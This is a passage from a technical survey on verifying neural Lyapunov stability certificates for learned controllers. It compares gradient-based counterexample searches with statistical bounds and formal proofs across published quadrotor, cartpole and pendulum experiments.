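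Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, ask whether a long run of successful tests means that the faults are gone or that the tests are ineffective. They study a program's testability, which is roughly the probability that a test exposes a fault if there is one. The share p has the same role here. They warn that making software faults easier to expose can make a program less trustworthy, because any fault that survives testing will then cause failures more often. PGD avoids this drawback because a better objective or step size enlarges the basin without changing the controller.

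In practice p is unknown, so one has to assign probabilities to its possible values, and this choice can outweigh the data. Suppose again that π = ½ and that all 300 restarts are clean. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable, the chance of a violation falls to 0.3 per cent. If instead every factor of ten between 10⁻⁸ and 1 is equally probable, the chance is still 40 per cent, and 60,000 clean restarts reduce it only to 27 per cent. The first assumption gives half the probability to basins that cover more than half the region, which is hard to believe of a trained network.

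Winkler and colleagues find the same sensitivity in the medical case. With no reactions in 167 patients, several standard priors meant to express ignorance give upper limits from nearly zero to 1.8 per cent. Their own prior, based on the older agent's record, has an average risk of 0.15 per cent and a 95 per cent chance that the true risk is below 0.75 per cent. It gives an upper limit of 0.11 per cent. They conclude that an analyst should put existing knowledge into the prior, because no prior is neutral when the event has never occurred.

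For learned controllers, the most relevant statistic would be how often certificates from the same training method passed a PGD search and later failed a formal proof. Bertolino and Strigini suggested in 1998 that software assessors could count how many similar programs had turned out to have no faults. They added that nobody was collecting suitable statistics, even where it was plausible that a program had a high probability of being faultless.

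### Repeated searches during training

A training loop searches for violations many times, and each search is another chance to miss one. Suppose that every check uses 300 new restarts and that V keeps a violation with p = 0.01. Each check misses it 4.9 per cent of the time. If training stops at the first clean check, the probability that the flawed networks pass at least once in twenty checks is

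1 − 0.951²⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The 1 per cent bound on p, calculated from the 300 clean restarts in the last search, assumes one search of fixed size. The program instead kept searching until a result was clean, which a reader who sees only the last search would not know.

Requiring several clean checks in a row makes flawed networks less likely to pass. Li and colleagues stop training only when their stored set of states has contained no counterexample for a chosen number of steps. If the rule in the example required three consecutive clean checks, the flawed networks would pass within twenty checks only about 0.2 per cent of the time. This figure assumes that each check draws new starting states and that the violation stays the same between checks.

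A final search with new random states restores the 3/N bound, provided the networks stay fixed while it runs. In their 1996 paper, Bertolino and Strigini describe the same rule for critical software. Testing starts again from the beginning after any repair, because nobody can be sure the repair worked, so only tests run after the last change support release.

The difficulty returns if the final search finds a violation and the researchers retrain and run another "final" search. The chance that some flawed version passes grows with each attempt. If they allow for twenty attempts, each search must have at most a 0.25 per cent chance of missing a violation to keep the total below 5 per cent. Since 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, each search needs only twice as many restarts as it would for a 5 per cent limit. Reporting the number of attempts lets readers make this correction.

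Training tends to remove the violations that are easy to find and leave the hard ones, and a fresh search afterwards does not correct for this. For example, suppose V starts with two violations, one that each restart finds with probability p = 0.01 and one with p = 0.00001, and training removes whatever the search finds. After twenty checks of 300 restarts each, the search has almost certainly found the first violation but has only a 6 per cent chance of having found the second. If the second violation remains, a final search of 300 restarts has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it, and a search of 60,000 restarts has a 45 per cent chance.

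Training thus first removes the violations with large basins, which the final search would find most easily. A clean result after training is weaker evidence than a clean result for a V that nobody had searched before, because any remaining violations are likely to have small basins. Li and colleagues also limit the size of their stored set and keep only the states with the largest violations, so small violations may receive little or no training. On their twelve-variable quadrotor, searches with more restarts and longer runs often still found counterexamples after prolonged training. A final search that uses the same objective and step size as the training search is the least likely to find what training missed.

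### Estimating the share of unseen basins

Even when a search finds no violation, the number of different local maxima of L at which its runs end hints at how many others there may be. If 300 runs all end at the same maximum, L probably has few maxima, but if they end at thirty different ones, the search has probably missed some.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan turn this idea into rules for stopping a search with many restarts, a method that optimization researchers call multistart. They count minima, but the argument is the same for maxima. Suppose that n runs have ended at w different optima. The data alone cannot limit the total number: the estimate that makes the observed result most probable is always infinity, because any number of tiny basins could have escaped the search. The authors therefore need a prior. They treat every possible number of optima as equally probable and, for a given number,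 every division of the region among their basins as equally probable. The expected share of the basins not yet seen is then

w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)).

This is also the probability that the next run will end at a new optimum. Their formulas give the following results for 300 runs.

| Different optima found | Expected share of unseen basins | Probability that none is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 99% |
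| 10 | 0.12% | 69% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 4% |

If L were below zero at every optimum found in all three searches, the rule of three would give each search the same bound of 1 per cent. But the searches differ in how many optima they found, and the third almost certainly has more maxima left to find, any of which could be a violation.

The first row depends heavily on the prior. It is also the typical case for a good certificate, since ascents tend to end at the equilibrium. One of the paper's simpler rules stops the search when the estimated number of optima, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found. If every run ends at the equilibrium, the search stops after about eight runs. In the one-dimensional example, eight runs miss the violation 39 per cent of the time.

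Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derive rules that weigh the computation needed for further runs against a penalty for stopping too soon. They tested four of these rules on seven standard functions with between two and ten minima. Finding each new minimum required roughly doubling the number of runs. On the function with ten minima, three of the four rules ended the search before it had found them all. The fourth, which applies the full penalty if even one minimum is missing, let the search find the last one and then continue for about twice as long as necessary.

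That fourth rule comes closest to what a Lyapunov certificate requires. Any missed violation invalidates the proof, however small its basin. In ordinary optimization, missing an optimum with a tiny basin may matter little, and one of the other rules is designed to give such optima little weight. *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (2007) adds three more rules, one based on how much of the region the search has covered, one on a comparison of expected with observed quantities, and one on another estimate of the number of minima.

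These rules apply to PGD only if the runs reach local maxima. A run that stops after ten steps may still be climbing, and two runs climbing toward the same maximum would then count as two maxima. If the objective is flat away from violations, almost every run stays where it started, so the number of endpoints is just the number of restarts. Programs that discard states near the equilibrium must still count the runs that end there, because those runs all belong to one basin.

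## Added assumptions that turn samples into a guarantee

Ruling out violations between the states a search visited requires an assumption about how the objective L behaves there. If that assumption can't be justified, the search can support only a claim about most states, not all of them.

### Covering a region with a Lipschitz constant

The objective L has Lipschitz constant C if a move of length r changes its value by at most C·r. Suppose C is 10 and L is below −0.1 at a sampled state. Then L is negative at every state within 0.1/10 = 0.01 of that state. If such neighbourhoods of sampled states cover the whole region, L is negative throughout and the decrease condition holds.

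To count the samples, take the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Each neighbourhood is then a cube 0.02 wide. A side of length 2 holds 100 of them, so the grid needs 100ⁿ points. (If C refers to straight-line distance, the corners of each cube must also lie within 0.01 of its centre, and the count rises to (100√n)ⁿ.)

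The number of points needed depends on C and the margin only through their ratio, which is 100 here. Multiplying V by 10 multiplies both by 10, so the count stays the same. The last column of the table gives the largest ratio at which 18 million points, the number of evaluations in the Van der Pol command, would cover the box.

| State variables | Grid points for a ratio of 100 | Largest ratio that 18 million points can cover |
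|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 16 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 |

In two dimensions, the computation used for a large PGD search could often be enough for a proof instead. A program that makes a billion evaluations per second would finish the grid in 17 minutes in six dimensions, but would need 32 million years in twelve.

Random samples can replace the grid, but they don't reduce the number of points needed. If L were zero or more at some state, it would be at least −0.1 throughout the cube around that state, which fills 1/100ⁿ of the box. By the rule of three, 3 × 100ⁿ random samples with L below −0.1 rule out such a cube, and therefore the violation, with 95 per cent confidence. (If the state is near the edge of the box, part of the cube lies outside, so more samples are needed.) The same argument works for PGD restarts if the program keeps the worst state it visited and treats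 any value of −0.1 or more as a failure. PGD may need far fewer restarts because its basins can be much wider than the cube, but we can't tell from C how wide they are.

The argument also requires a true upper limit C on the slope, and an estimate from samples can be far too low. In the one-dimensional example, L has a slope of at most 4 away from the bump and up to about 127 on the bump's sides. If every sample misses the bump, the estimate of C will be 4 or less. At x = 0.75, L is −1.125, so with C = 4 this sample appears to rule out every violation within 0.28 of it, including the real one at 0.8.

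The margin disappears near the equilibrium. Both ∇V and f are zero at that point, so L typically shrinks with the square of the distance from it. Without its bump, the one-dimensional example has L = −2x², with C = 4 on the whole interval, and a sample at x rules out violations only within x²/2. Covering the interval from 0.1 to 1 takes 9 samples, starting from 0.01 takes about 100, and starting from 0.001 takes about 1,000. The slope of L also shrinks near zero, so with a separate constant for each part of the region, three samples cover each factor of ten in distance. Still, no finite number of samples reaches the equilibrium, so covering methods leave out a set around it.

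### Sampling more densely only where necessary

Bobiti and Lazar proved stability from evenly spaced samples in 2015, for discrete-time systems with known equations, and later allowed uneven spacing. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, credit them with some of the first work of this kind and extend the idea to black-box systems. For such a system, a program can compute the velocity f at any state it chooses but has no formula for f. It does have a formula for V and a Lipschitz constant C for f. If s is a sampled state, then at any other state x

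∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·f(s) + C ‖∇V(x)‖ ‖x − s‖.

The first term on the right uses the velocity at s in place of the unknown velocity at x. The second is the largest error this substitution can cause. If the sum is negative, V decreases at x. Hsieh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently dense grid always succeeds if V satisfies the decrease condition on a closed, bounded region that excludes the equilibrium.

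Their own method starts from a coarse grid and divides the region into triangles (or higher-dimensional equivalents) with samples at the corners. For each triangle, the solver dReal looks for a state where none of the corners' bounds guarantees that V falls. If there is none, V falls throughout the triangle. Otherwise, the program computes f at the state dReal returned. If V does not fall there, the learner proposes another V. If V does fall, the bounds were too loose, and the new sample is used to split the triangle into smaller ones.

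For the Van der Pol oscillator, this took fewer than 500 samples and under two seconds, whereas an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues used an even grid of 9 million samples. The reduction in samples was much smaller for an inverted pendulum with a neural controller. That controller reacts so sharply that the Lipschitz constant is on the order of 10,000, compared with 10 to 100 for the other three systems in the same group. The program stopped without a result after 78,182 samples, because it would have needed triangles less than a ten-thousandth of a unit across. A separate check using the pendulum's equations proved that the V it had found was valid.

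All the test systems have two or three variables. For one system with three, the program needed 2,589 samples in a ball of radius 1 and 44,415 in a ball of radius 5, and at radius 10 it reached the four-hour limit. For another system, it exceeded 500,000 samples even at radius 1. The initial grid alone has 6ⁿ points for n variables, or about 1.7 million for eight. The method also takes the Lipschitz constant as given, and the authors leave combining it with ways of estimating that constant to future work.

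### Networks with built-in derivative bounds

A network's Lipschitz constant is easier to bound if the designer limits it from the start. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build V and the controller from layers whose weights cannot produce a slope above a chosen value. They also use the weights to bound the second and third derivatives of V. They assume known dynamics plus a disturbance of limited size, such as wind.

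Their verifier uses branch and bound. For a box with centre m and half-widths v, a Lipschitz constant C gives

L(x) ≤ L(m) + C‖v‖.

If L is smooth and its second derivatives are at most H in size, a Taylor expansion gives

L(x) ≤ L(m) + |∇L(m)|·v + ½H‖v‖².

The program computes the gradient at the centre, so the only unknown part is the last term, which falls to a quarter when the box halves in width. For an accuracy of δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows like (C/δ)ⁿ with the first bound and (H/δ)ⁿᐟ² with the second, apart from factors that depend on n and the shape of the box. With C = H = 10 and δ = 0.1, these are 100ⁿ and 10ⁿ, so the second bound needs a million times fewer boxes in six dimensions, though the number still grows exponentially with n.

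Wei and colleagues report these times for proving the decrease condition on a graphics processor, with a two-layer network as V.

| System | State variables | Lipschitz constant only | With derivative bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not reported | 8 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

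α,β-CROWN took 4 to 9 seconds on the pendulum, depending on the depth of V, and stopped with numerical or internal errors on the paper's other five systems.

For the robot arm, proving that V is positive took only 9 seconds. The decrease condition is harder to prove, partly because the controller's output has kinks, for instance where a motor reaches its limit, which make a Taylor expansion of the whole condition impossible. The method instead expands V and the dynamics separately and bounds the controller using its Lipschitz constant. Halving a box's width only halves the part of the error that comes from this Lipschitz bound.

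The proof excludes a ball around the equilibrium. For the arm, this ball has a radius of 0.24, and the box around it extends only 0.5 from the centre in its narrowest direction. The proof therefore shows that the arm ends up near its resting point, but not that it settles there. The program reports success either when its bounds establish the condition on every box, or when the upper and lower bounds on the worst value come within 10⁻⁶ of each other and it has found no violation. For the quadrotor and the arm, the condition requires V to fall at a rate of only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the equilibrium, so the second kind of success would allow V to rise very slowly at some states less than one unit away.

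### Bounds on the share of violating trajectories

Without a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, samples can still put an upper limit on how common violations are. The 3/N bound does this when V is fixed before sampling. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) treats the harder case in which the same samples also determine V.

Boffi and colleagues draw N random starting states, record the trajectory from each, and choose any V that satisfies the decrease condition with a fixed margin along all N trajectories. The error of this V is the probability that a trajectory from a new random start breaks the condition, without the margin, at any moment. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error is at most k/N, where k is the effective number of parameters in V. A similar result already existed for convex optimization, under the name of random convex programs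 or the scenario approach. If a solution with k adjustable numbers satisfies N randomly drawn constraints, it breaks a new one with probability on the order of k/N. Boffi and colleagues use this sharper version to calculate bounds when their training problem is convex.

The factor k appears in the bound because the same data are used to train V and to test it. With 60,000 trajectories, the k/N bound on the error is of the order of 0.02 per cent for a V with 10 coefficients, but 17 per cent for a network with 10,000 effective parameters, which is almost useless. Testing a finished V of any size on 60,000 new trajectories without finding a violation would give a bound of 0.005 per cent. Testing on fresh samples is therefore better when a simulator is available, and the k/N bound is best kept for cases where new data are hard to get.

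Counting trajectories also makes violations easier to detect, as simulation did in the one-dimensional example. Boffi and colleagues require V to keep falling at a minimum rate wherever it is positive, so a trajectory that stalls just above the violation in that example breaks their form of the condition.

The theorem assumes that the starting states are independent draws from one distribution, that all trajectories stay within a bounded set, and that V and its gradient are bounded. It does not need the equations of motion. The error bound also implies global stability guarantees and a limit on the volume of the violating states that tends to zero as N grows. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) extends the approach to systems with disturbances, where V has to pass under the worst disturbance allowed on each trajectory. The number of variables does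 not appear in k/N, although controlling a larger system usually takes a larger network.

### When a small violating set is harmless

Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove that trajectories can converge to the neighbourhood of the equilibrium even though V rises at some states. They consider a bounded band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and require V to fall faster than aV, with a positive, except on a set Ω. Their theorem has four further hypotheses:

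- f and ∇V have finite Lipschitz constants on the band.
- f is not zero anywhere in the band, so the system has no resting point there.
- The fastest rise of V in the band is below a·c₁, the slowest fall required outside Ω.
- Each connected piece of Ω has a volume below a threshold ε̄.

Every trajectory that starts far enough inside the outer threshold then never crosses it. Along the trajectory, V eventually reaches a value close to c₁ and stays at or below that value.

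The proof compares volumes to show that a trajectory can't stay in Ω for long. The rate of change of V has a Lipschitz constant, so if V falls clearly too slowly at some state, it also falls too slowly throughout a ball of some radius γ around that state. A trajectory through such states therefore sweeps out a tube of radius γ inside Ω. The volume of the tube is its length times its cross-section, so if Ω is small, the tube must be short. A limit on the curvature of the path prevents the trajectory from circling inside its own tube. Because f is never zero, the trajectory has a minimum speed and soon leaves. V may rise briefly during such a short crossing, but it ends lower than it began. V can have a net increase only along a trajectory that starts inside Ω, and the theorem allows for this by requiring starting states to be away from the outer threshold.

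The second hypothesis excludes the one-dimensional example, where trajectories stall at a resting point at 0.8034. In one dimension, there is always such a resting point when V rises at one state and falls on either side of it, because the velocity must change sign and so pass through zero.

A PGD search that finds no violations supplies only part of what the theorem requires. If its objective tests whether V falls faster than aV, not just whether V falls, and its starting points are drawn uniformly from the band, the 3/N bound limits the total volume of Ω and therefore the volume of each piece. Liu and colleagues suggest random sampling to bound this volume. The hypotheses about resting points and the fastest rise concern every state in the band, so a search can refute them but not prove them. The Lipschitz constants must come from analyzing the networks and the dynamics.

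The volume condition is also very demanding in high dimensions. The threshold ε̄ is proportional to the volume of a ball of radius γ in n − 1 dimensions, and γ is smaller than the margin a·c₁ divided by the Lipschitz constant of the rate of change of V. With the ratio of 100 used above, γ is below 0.01. If, for illustration, γ equals 0.01, the other factor in ε̄ is 1, and the band has the volume of the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, then the rule of three requires 600 clean samples in two dimensions, 4 × 10¹¹ in six and 7 × 10²⁵ in twelve. In six dimensions, this is close to the number of grid points needed to prove the ordinary decrease condition outright with the same Lipschitz constant. In twelve, it is about 70 times the corresponding number of grid points. The theorem is therefore more useful when a violation is known to exist and to be small than when a search has found none.

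The distance that trajectories must keep from the two thresholds also grows with the dimension n. It is proportional to ε¹ᐟⁿ, where ε is the bound on the volume of each piece. For ε = 10⁻¹², ε¹ᐟⁿ is one millionth in two dimensions, 0.01 in six and 0.1 in twelve.

### Statistical models and conformal bounds

Another approach replaces the strict limit on slope with a probability model of L. A Gaussian process treats the values of L at different states as normally distributed random variables whose correlation weakens with distance. Given some samples, the model gives a mean and standard deviation for L at every other state, which determine the probability that L is positive there. Averaging that probability over the region gives the expected share of violating states.

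Part-X, a testing method by Pedrielli and colleagues, uses such models to estimate the volume of inputs that falsify a requirement. It splits the region into parts, fits a model to each, and concentrates further samples on the parts it cannot yet classify. For a Lyapunov function, it would estimate the violating volume even when no sample is a violation, but the estimate would be only as reliable as the models.

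Such a model would get the one-dimensional example wrong. Samples that miss the bump lie exactly on the parabola −2x², so the fitted model predicts a smooth function and assigns almost no probability to a violation at 0.8. To assign more than a negligible probability, the model would need a correlation distance of about 0.01, the width of the bump. Each sample would then provide little information about states farther away than that, and covering the box would take about 100ⁿ samples.

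Conformal prediction needs no model of L. With V fixed, the program draws N random states, then one more in the same way, and computes L at each. Each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. If only the last state shows a violation, its value must be the largest, so this happens with probability at most 1/(N + 1), or one in 60,001 for N = 60,000. This probability is an average over all the sets of samples the program might have drawn. For 95 per cent confidence in the result from one particular set, the bound is again 3/N.

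The calculation is the same for any number of variables and any L, but it requires the new state to come from the same distribution as the samples. The states a machine passes through don't follow that distribution, because its motion carries it towards some parts of the region and away from others, as in the stalling trajectories of the one-dimensional example. Scoring each random start by the largest value of L along its whole trajectory solves this problem if the machine's actual starting states follow the distribution used in the test.

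## Published controllers checked by search, by simulation and by proof

Calculations with invented basins show how badly a gradient search could fail, but not how often it fails on controllers that people train. The best evidence of the failure rate comes from models that researchers checked in more than one way. The table collects cases from Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues. "Clean" means that a separate PGD search after training found no violation. "In training" means that the paper reports PGD only as a source of counterexamples for the training loop.

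| Paper | System | State variables | PGD search | Formal proof | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Six small tasks | 2 | clean in 5 of 5 runs each | complete | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Cartpole | 4 | clean in 5 of 5 runs | complete | 76,443 seconds (21 hours) |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | clean in 5 of 5 runs | only that trajectories never leave one sublevel set | 209,504 seconds (58 hours) |
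| Li and colleagues | Vertical take-off aircraft; ducted fan | 6 | clean in 5 of 5 runs each | none | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | in training | complete | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | in training | complete | 8.9 hours |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | in training | complete | 144 seconds, or 49 with a head start from training |
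| Shi and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | in training | undecided, then complete | over 12 hours, then 0.8 hours with the head start |

The quadrotor with lidar has four physical state variables: its height, its tilt and their rates of change. Its controller receives only the lidar's distance readings, so a second network estimates the state. The errors in these four estimates count as additional variables, for a total of eight.

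A model with a complete proof has no violations, so it passes every correct search. Agreement between search and proof is therefore informative only if researchers also report the models that passed the search and then failed the proof. Li and colleagues come closest to doing this, because they report every run.

### Three checks on the same models

Li and colleagues trained five models for each task, each from a different random seed. Their two-variable tasks are the Van der Pol oscillator, a mass pushed along a line, the pendulum, and a vehicle that follows a curved path. The pendulum and the vehicle each appear twice, once with a generous limit on the control and once with a tight one. With the cartpole, there are seven tasks and 35 models, all of which passed simulation, search and proof.

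The training has two stages. The first shapes the controller and V together, using short simulations and an equation that an ideal V would satisfy. The second is a counterexample-guided loop that uses PGD. Models for the cartpole and the planar quadrotor were also retrained with parts of the method left out. Those trained with only the first stage passed simulation in 100 per cent of runs but passed the PGD search in none. Those trained with only the second stage failed even simulation.

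The first-stage models therefore had the same perfect score in simulation as the finished ones. Their controllers worked, but their V did not satisfy the decrease condition, much like the energy function of the balanced pendulum. The PGD search found violations every time. This was probably not a hard test of the search, because the first stage does not look for violations and may have left many of them.

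The finished models are a harder test, but the search is no longer an independent check on them. Training ends only when PGD stops finding violations, so almost any finished model will pass a final search with a similar objective and settings.

The formal proof is independent of the training loop, and it gave the same result as the search in all 35 cases. Even if the 35 models were independent samples of what this method produces on such tasks, the share of models that pass the search but fail the proof could be as high as 8 per cent, since 0.92³⁵ is about 0.05. Five models of the same pendulum are hardly independent, so the real bound is weaker. The bound also doesn't cover systems with more than four variables.

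If the verifier's own search inside a sub-box finds a violation that the search of the whole region missed, the program moves the nearer threshold of the band past it. The program reports failure only if the two thresholds meet, so a model with a violation near the edge of its band can pass the search of the whole region, have its band narrowed slightly during the proof, and still count as a success.

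Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their final thresholds limit how serious such violations can have been. V runs from 0 to 1 in their design, and in the examples they list for these seven tasks, the lower threshold is at most 0.022 and the upper one at least 0.95. A violation in the middle of the band would have moved one threshold about halfway across, so any violations the search missed in these examples must have been close to the band's edges.

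### A thin band in six variables

The example proof for the cartpole took about ten times as long as training it. For the systems with six variables, Li and colleagues have no complete proof, and they call formal verification of these systems challenging. (A quadrotor with twelve variables passed only simulation.)

For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did prove that V falls wherever it is between 0.2 and 0.20001, and that no trajectory in this sublevel set leaves through the edge of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V at or below 0.2 therefore stays there. The proof does not show that these trajectories converge, because it does not rule out that they circle inside the set forever. The listed thresholds for this quadrotor are 0.096 and 0.89, so the band checked by search alone is nearly 80,000 times as wide, measured in V.

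The proof for this band took 58 hours partly because the band is thin in only one direction. It surrounds the whole sublevel set, so the verifier has to cover a five-dimensional surface with small boxes. On each box it must also bound the product of ∇V and f, which straight lines approximate poorly.

A proof is possible for some systems with six variables. Yang and colleagues completed one for a planar quadrotor in 1.1 hours, and Shi and colleagues completed one in 49 seconds. Both papers work in discrete time, where the condition compares two values of V and contains no gradient. For this system, both use a quadratic V and a controller with two layers of eight units.

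The proved regions are also much smaller than the searched ones. Shi and colleagues proved a region with a volume of 54, while Li and colleagues searched one with an average volume of 6.6 million. The searched region is about 120,000 times larger, or seven times as wide in each of the six directions. For the vertical take-off aircraft, Shi and colleagues proved a region of volume 47 in 16 seconds, and Li and colleagues searched one of volume 19,000. Someone who wants to stabilize one of these machines can therefore choose a small region with a proof or a much larger one in which a search found no violations.

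### Proofs that followed a search in training

Yang and colleagues used PGD to decide which designs to try to verify. Under the older condition, which covers the whole box, PGD always found violations for both quadrotors, so attempting a proof was pointless. Under the new condition, the proofs for both quadrotors succeeded.

Shi and colleagues ran the released code and measured 8.1 minutes of training for the planar quadrotor and 7.5 minutes for the one with lidar. The proof took 8 times as long as training for the first and 71 times as long for the second. Finding out that a design has failed therefore takes minutes if PGD can detect the failure, and possibly hours if only the verifier can.

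Shi and colleagues argue that training on individual counterexamples produces models that are hard to verify. PGD can remove every violation it finds and still leave V so close to failing, or so irregular, that the verifier's bounds are inconclusive until the boxes are tiny. Their training lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each sub-box, the same kind of quantity the verifier computes later. The PGD term has a weight of only 0.0001 and is meant to remove most violations early, so that the rest of the training can be devoted to making the bounds conclusive.

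For the planar quadrotor, this approach saved no time overall, because training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes and this cancelled the time saved on the proof. For the lidar quadrotor, total time fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8, and the proved region had 164 times the volume.

### What an undecided proof means

A proof can fail to finish even when the condition holds, as happened with the lidar quadrotor of Shi and colleagues. By default, α,β-CROWN starts from the whole box and splits it automatically. After 12 hours it had not reached an answer.

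Training had already divided the same box into 20 million sub-boxes, with the smallest ones where the bounds were hardest to establish. Starting from these sub-boxes, the verifier completed the proof in 0.8 hours after examining 2.7 billion boxes. Both runs checked the same condition for the same controller and V. No violation existed, and the first run reached its time limit because of how it divided the box.

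The same thing happened on a smaller scale within that model. At the end of training, the bounds were conclusive on 94 per cent of the sub-boxes and left about 1.2 million undecided. The proof later showed that none of the undecided sub-boxes contained a violation.

Whether a valid certificate is proved can also depend on the verifier. In Li and colleagues' tests on the Van der Pol oscillator, dReal took nearly 11 hours to complete a proof that α,β-CROWN finished in 4 seconds. With a one-hour limit, dReal would have left the certificate undecided. For the cartpole, dReal returned no answer.

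An undecided proof does not imply a violation, but it can change the probability of one. Let u be the probability that the verifier runs out of time on a valid certificate and leaves it undecided, and m the probability that it leaves a flawed one undecided because it fails to find the violation. An undecided result multiplies the odds of a violation by m/u.

For example, suppose the probability of a violation was 5 per cent before the attempt and m is 0.5. If the verifier usually finishes on valid certificates of this kind, with u = 0.1, an undecided result raises the probability to 21 per cent. If it rarely finishes, with u = 0.9, the probability falls to 3 per cent, because the verifier has spent hours searching for violations without finding one. A timeout therefore suggests a violation only where proofs normally succeed, and they normally don't for someone who uses PGD because proofs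 don't scale.

Timeouts can make the certified region smaller than the true one, but never larger. In their search for the largest certifiable sublevel set, Yang and colleagues lower the threshold whenever a proof attempt does not succeed, whether the condition was refuted or the attempt timed out.

### Models that do not reach publication

Authors mostly report the models that worked. When verification fails, Shi and colleagues suggest continuing to train, as earlier authors did, because the improved model may be easier to verify. They also set the target region size for each system as high as training allows. A proof of the final model holds however many earlier models failed, so neither practice weakens their results.

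The value of a search that finds no violations depends on the share of searched models that are flawed. Suppose a search misses the violations in 10 per cent of flawed models. If training produces a valid certificate 90 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent of the models that pass are flawed. If training succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, 29 per cent of the models that pass are flawed. The search is equally thorough in both cases, and a reader who sees only one successful model can't tell which case applies.

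Few papers report how often their training succeeds. Li and colleagues measured this for two earlier methods, with five runs on each system. The method of Yang and colleagues succeeded in 30 of 35 runs, and the method of Shi and colleagues in 30 of 45. On the cartpole, the method of Shi and colleagues succeeded in one of five runs, whereas the original paper lists a single cartpole model with a complete proof. The comparison may be unfair to the older methods, since researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. The results still show that a method can fail often even when its paper reports a success.

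Li and colleagues' own perfect record also follows some selection. They write that several settings, such as the weights of the terms in the training loss, need careful tuning. If they tuned these settings before the five reported runs, the record doesn't include the models that failed during tuning.

The most informative model for judging PGD would be one that passed a thorough search and then failed formal verification. Such models are also the least likely to be published. When a verifier finds a violation, researchers naturally add it to the training set and keep training, so the flawed version goes unreported. Researchers who stop at the search don't find out that their model is flawed.

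### How far proofs reach in recent work

Recent papers differ in how many variables they can handle and in how they check the result. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to ten variables by restricting the form of V. It builds V from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Such a network is linear on each of a finite number of flat-sided regions, so ∇V is constant within a region. Only f then varies within a region in the product ∇V·f, which causes much difficulty for smooth networks.

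Their program lists all the regions that a given V creates. V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at the corners, so checking that V is positive takes a finite number of evaluations. The equilibrium, where V is zero, must be one of the corners. The program checks the decrease condition by branch and bound within each region, using the exact equations of motion. It returns any violations to the training loop as counterexamples. The proof leaves out a box around the equilibrium that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction.

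The ten-variable system models an epidemic, and each variable is the level of infection at one node of a network. It has no controller, so only V is learned. Training and proving a certificate took 77 seconds on average, and V had only about a hundred linear regions. A robot arm with two joints was much harder, although it has just four variables. Its neural controller has four layers of 64 units, V had about 3,000 regions, and the program took 3,194 seconds, close to the one-hour limit.

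The number of variables is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. An epidemic model with ten variables and simple equations took one fortieth of the time of an arm with four variables and a large controller. In the same comparison, two other verifiers reached the time limit on the arm, and Li and colleagues' method stopped with an error during the proof. The certificates in these failed attempts may or may not have been valid. Yarbrough and colleagues average their times only over the runs that converged, which leaves out runs that never produced a certificate.

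Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a piecewise linear V of this kind is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof, here a single violating state, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no program can decide every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Better verifiers can make it feasible to check particular systems, but some will remain infeasible.

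| Paper | Largest system with a complete proof | Systems checked by search but not fully proved | Settings given for the final search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cartpole, 4 variables | Three systems with 6 variables | none |
| Shi and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar, 8 variables | none | – |
| Niloy and colleagues | none | Pendulum with 2 variables and 1 parameter; quadrotor with 6 variables and 3 parameters | a million samples, tolerance of 10⁻³ |
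| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic, 10 variables, no controller; robot arm, 4 variables, neural controller | none | – |

### Claims that rest on search and simulation

Niloy and colleagues had no proof even for a pendulum with two state variables and one varying parameter. They wanted to certify the states where V is at most ρ for every value of the parameter. The obstacle was that this precondition contains a maximum over the parameter, which existing verifiers do not directly accept, rather than the size of the system.

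A simpler condition would avoid this problem. It requires V(x, w), where w is the parameter, to decrease at every pair (x, w) with V(x, w) ≤ ρ, except at the equilibrium, for every allowed rate of change of w. If the states in these pairs also stay away from the edge of the box, V can never rise above ρ along a trajectory that starts with V ≤ ρ. Trajectories from every state that Niloy and colleagues want to certify would then converge. The precondition would be an ordinary sublevel set, which α,β-CROWN can handle, and for the pendulum (x, w) has only three variables.

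The simpler condition covers more pairs than the original, so it is harder to satisfy. The PGD search found that the published networks violate even the original condition, so it could not have been proved for them. The 3/N bound applies only to searches that find no violations, so it doesn't apply here.

In their simulations, the quadrotor started from a million states in the estimated region of attraction and reached the equilibrium every time. The wind varied over time in the same way in every run, whereas the theorem covers every variation within given limits. The simulated wind was still a demanding example, because it changed faster than those limits allow.

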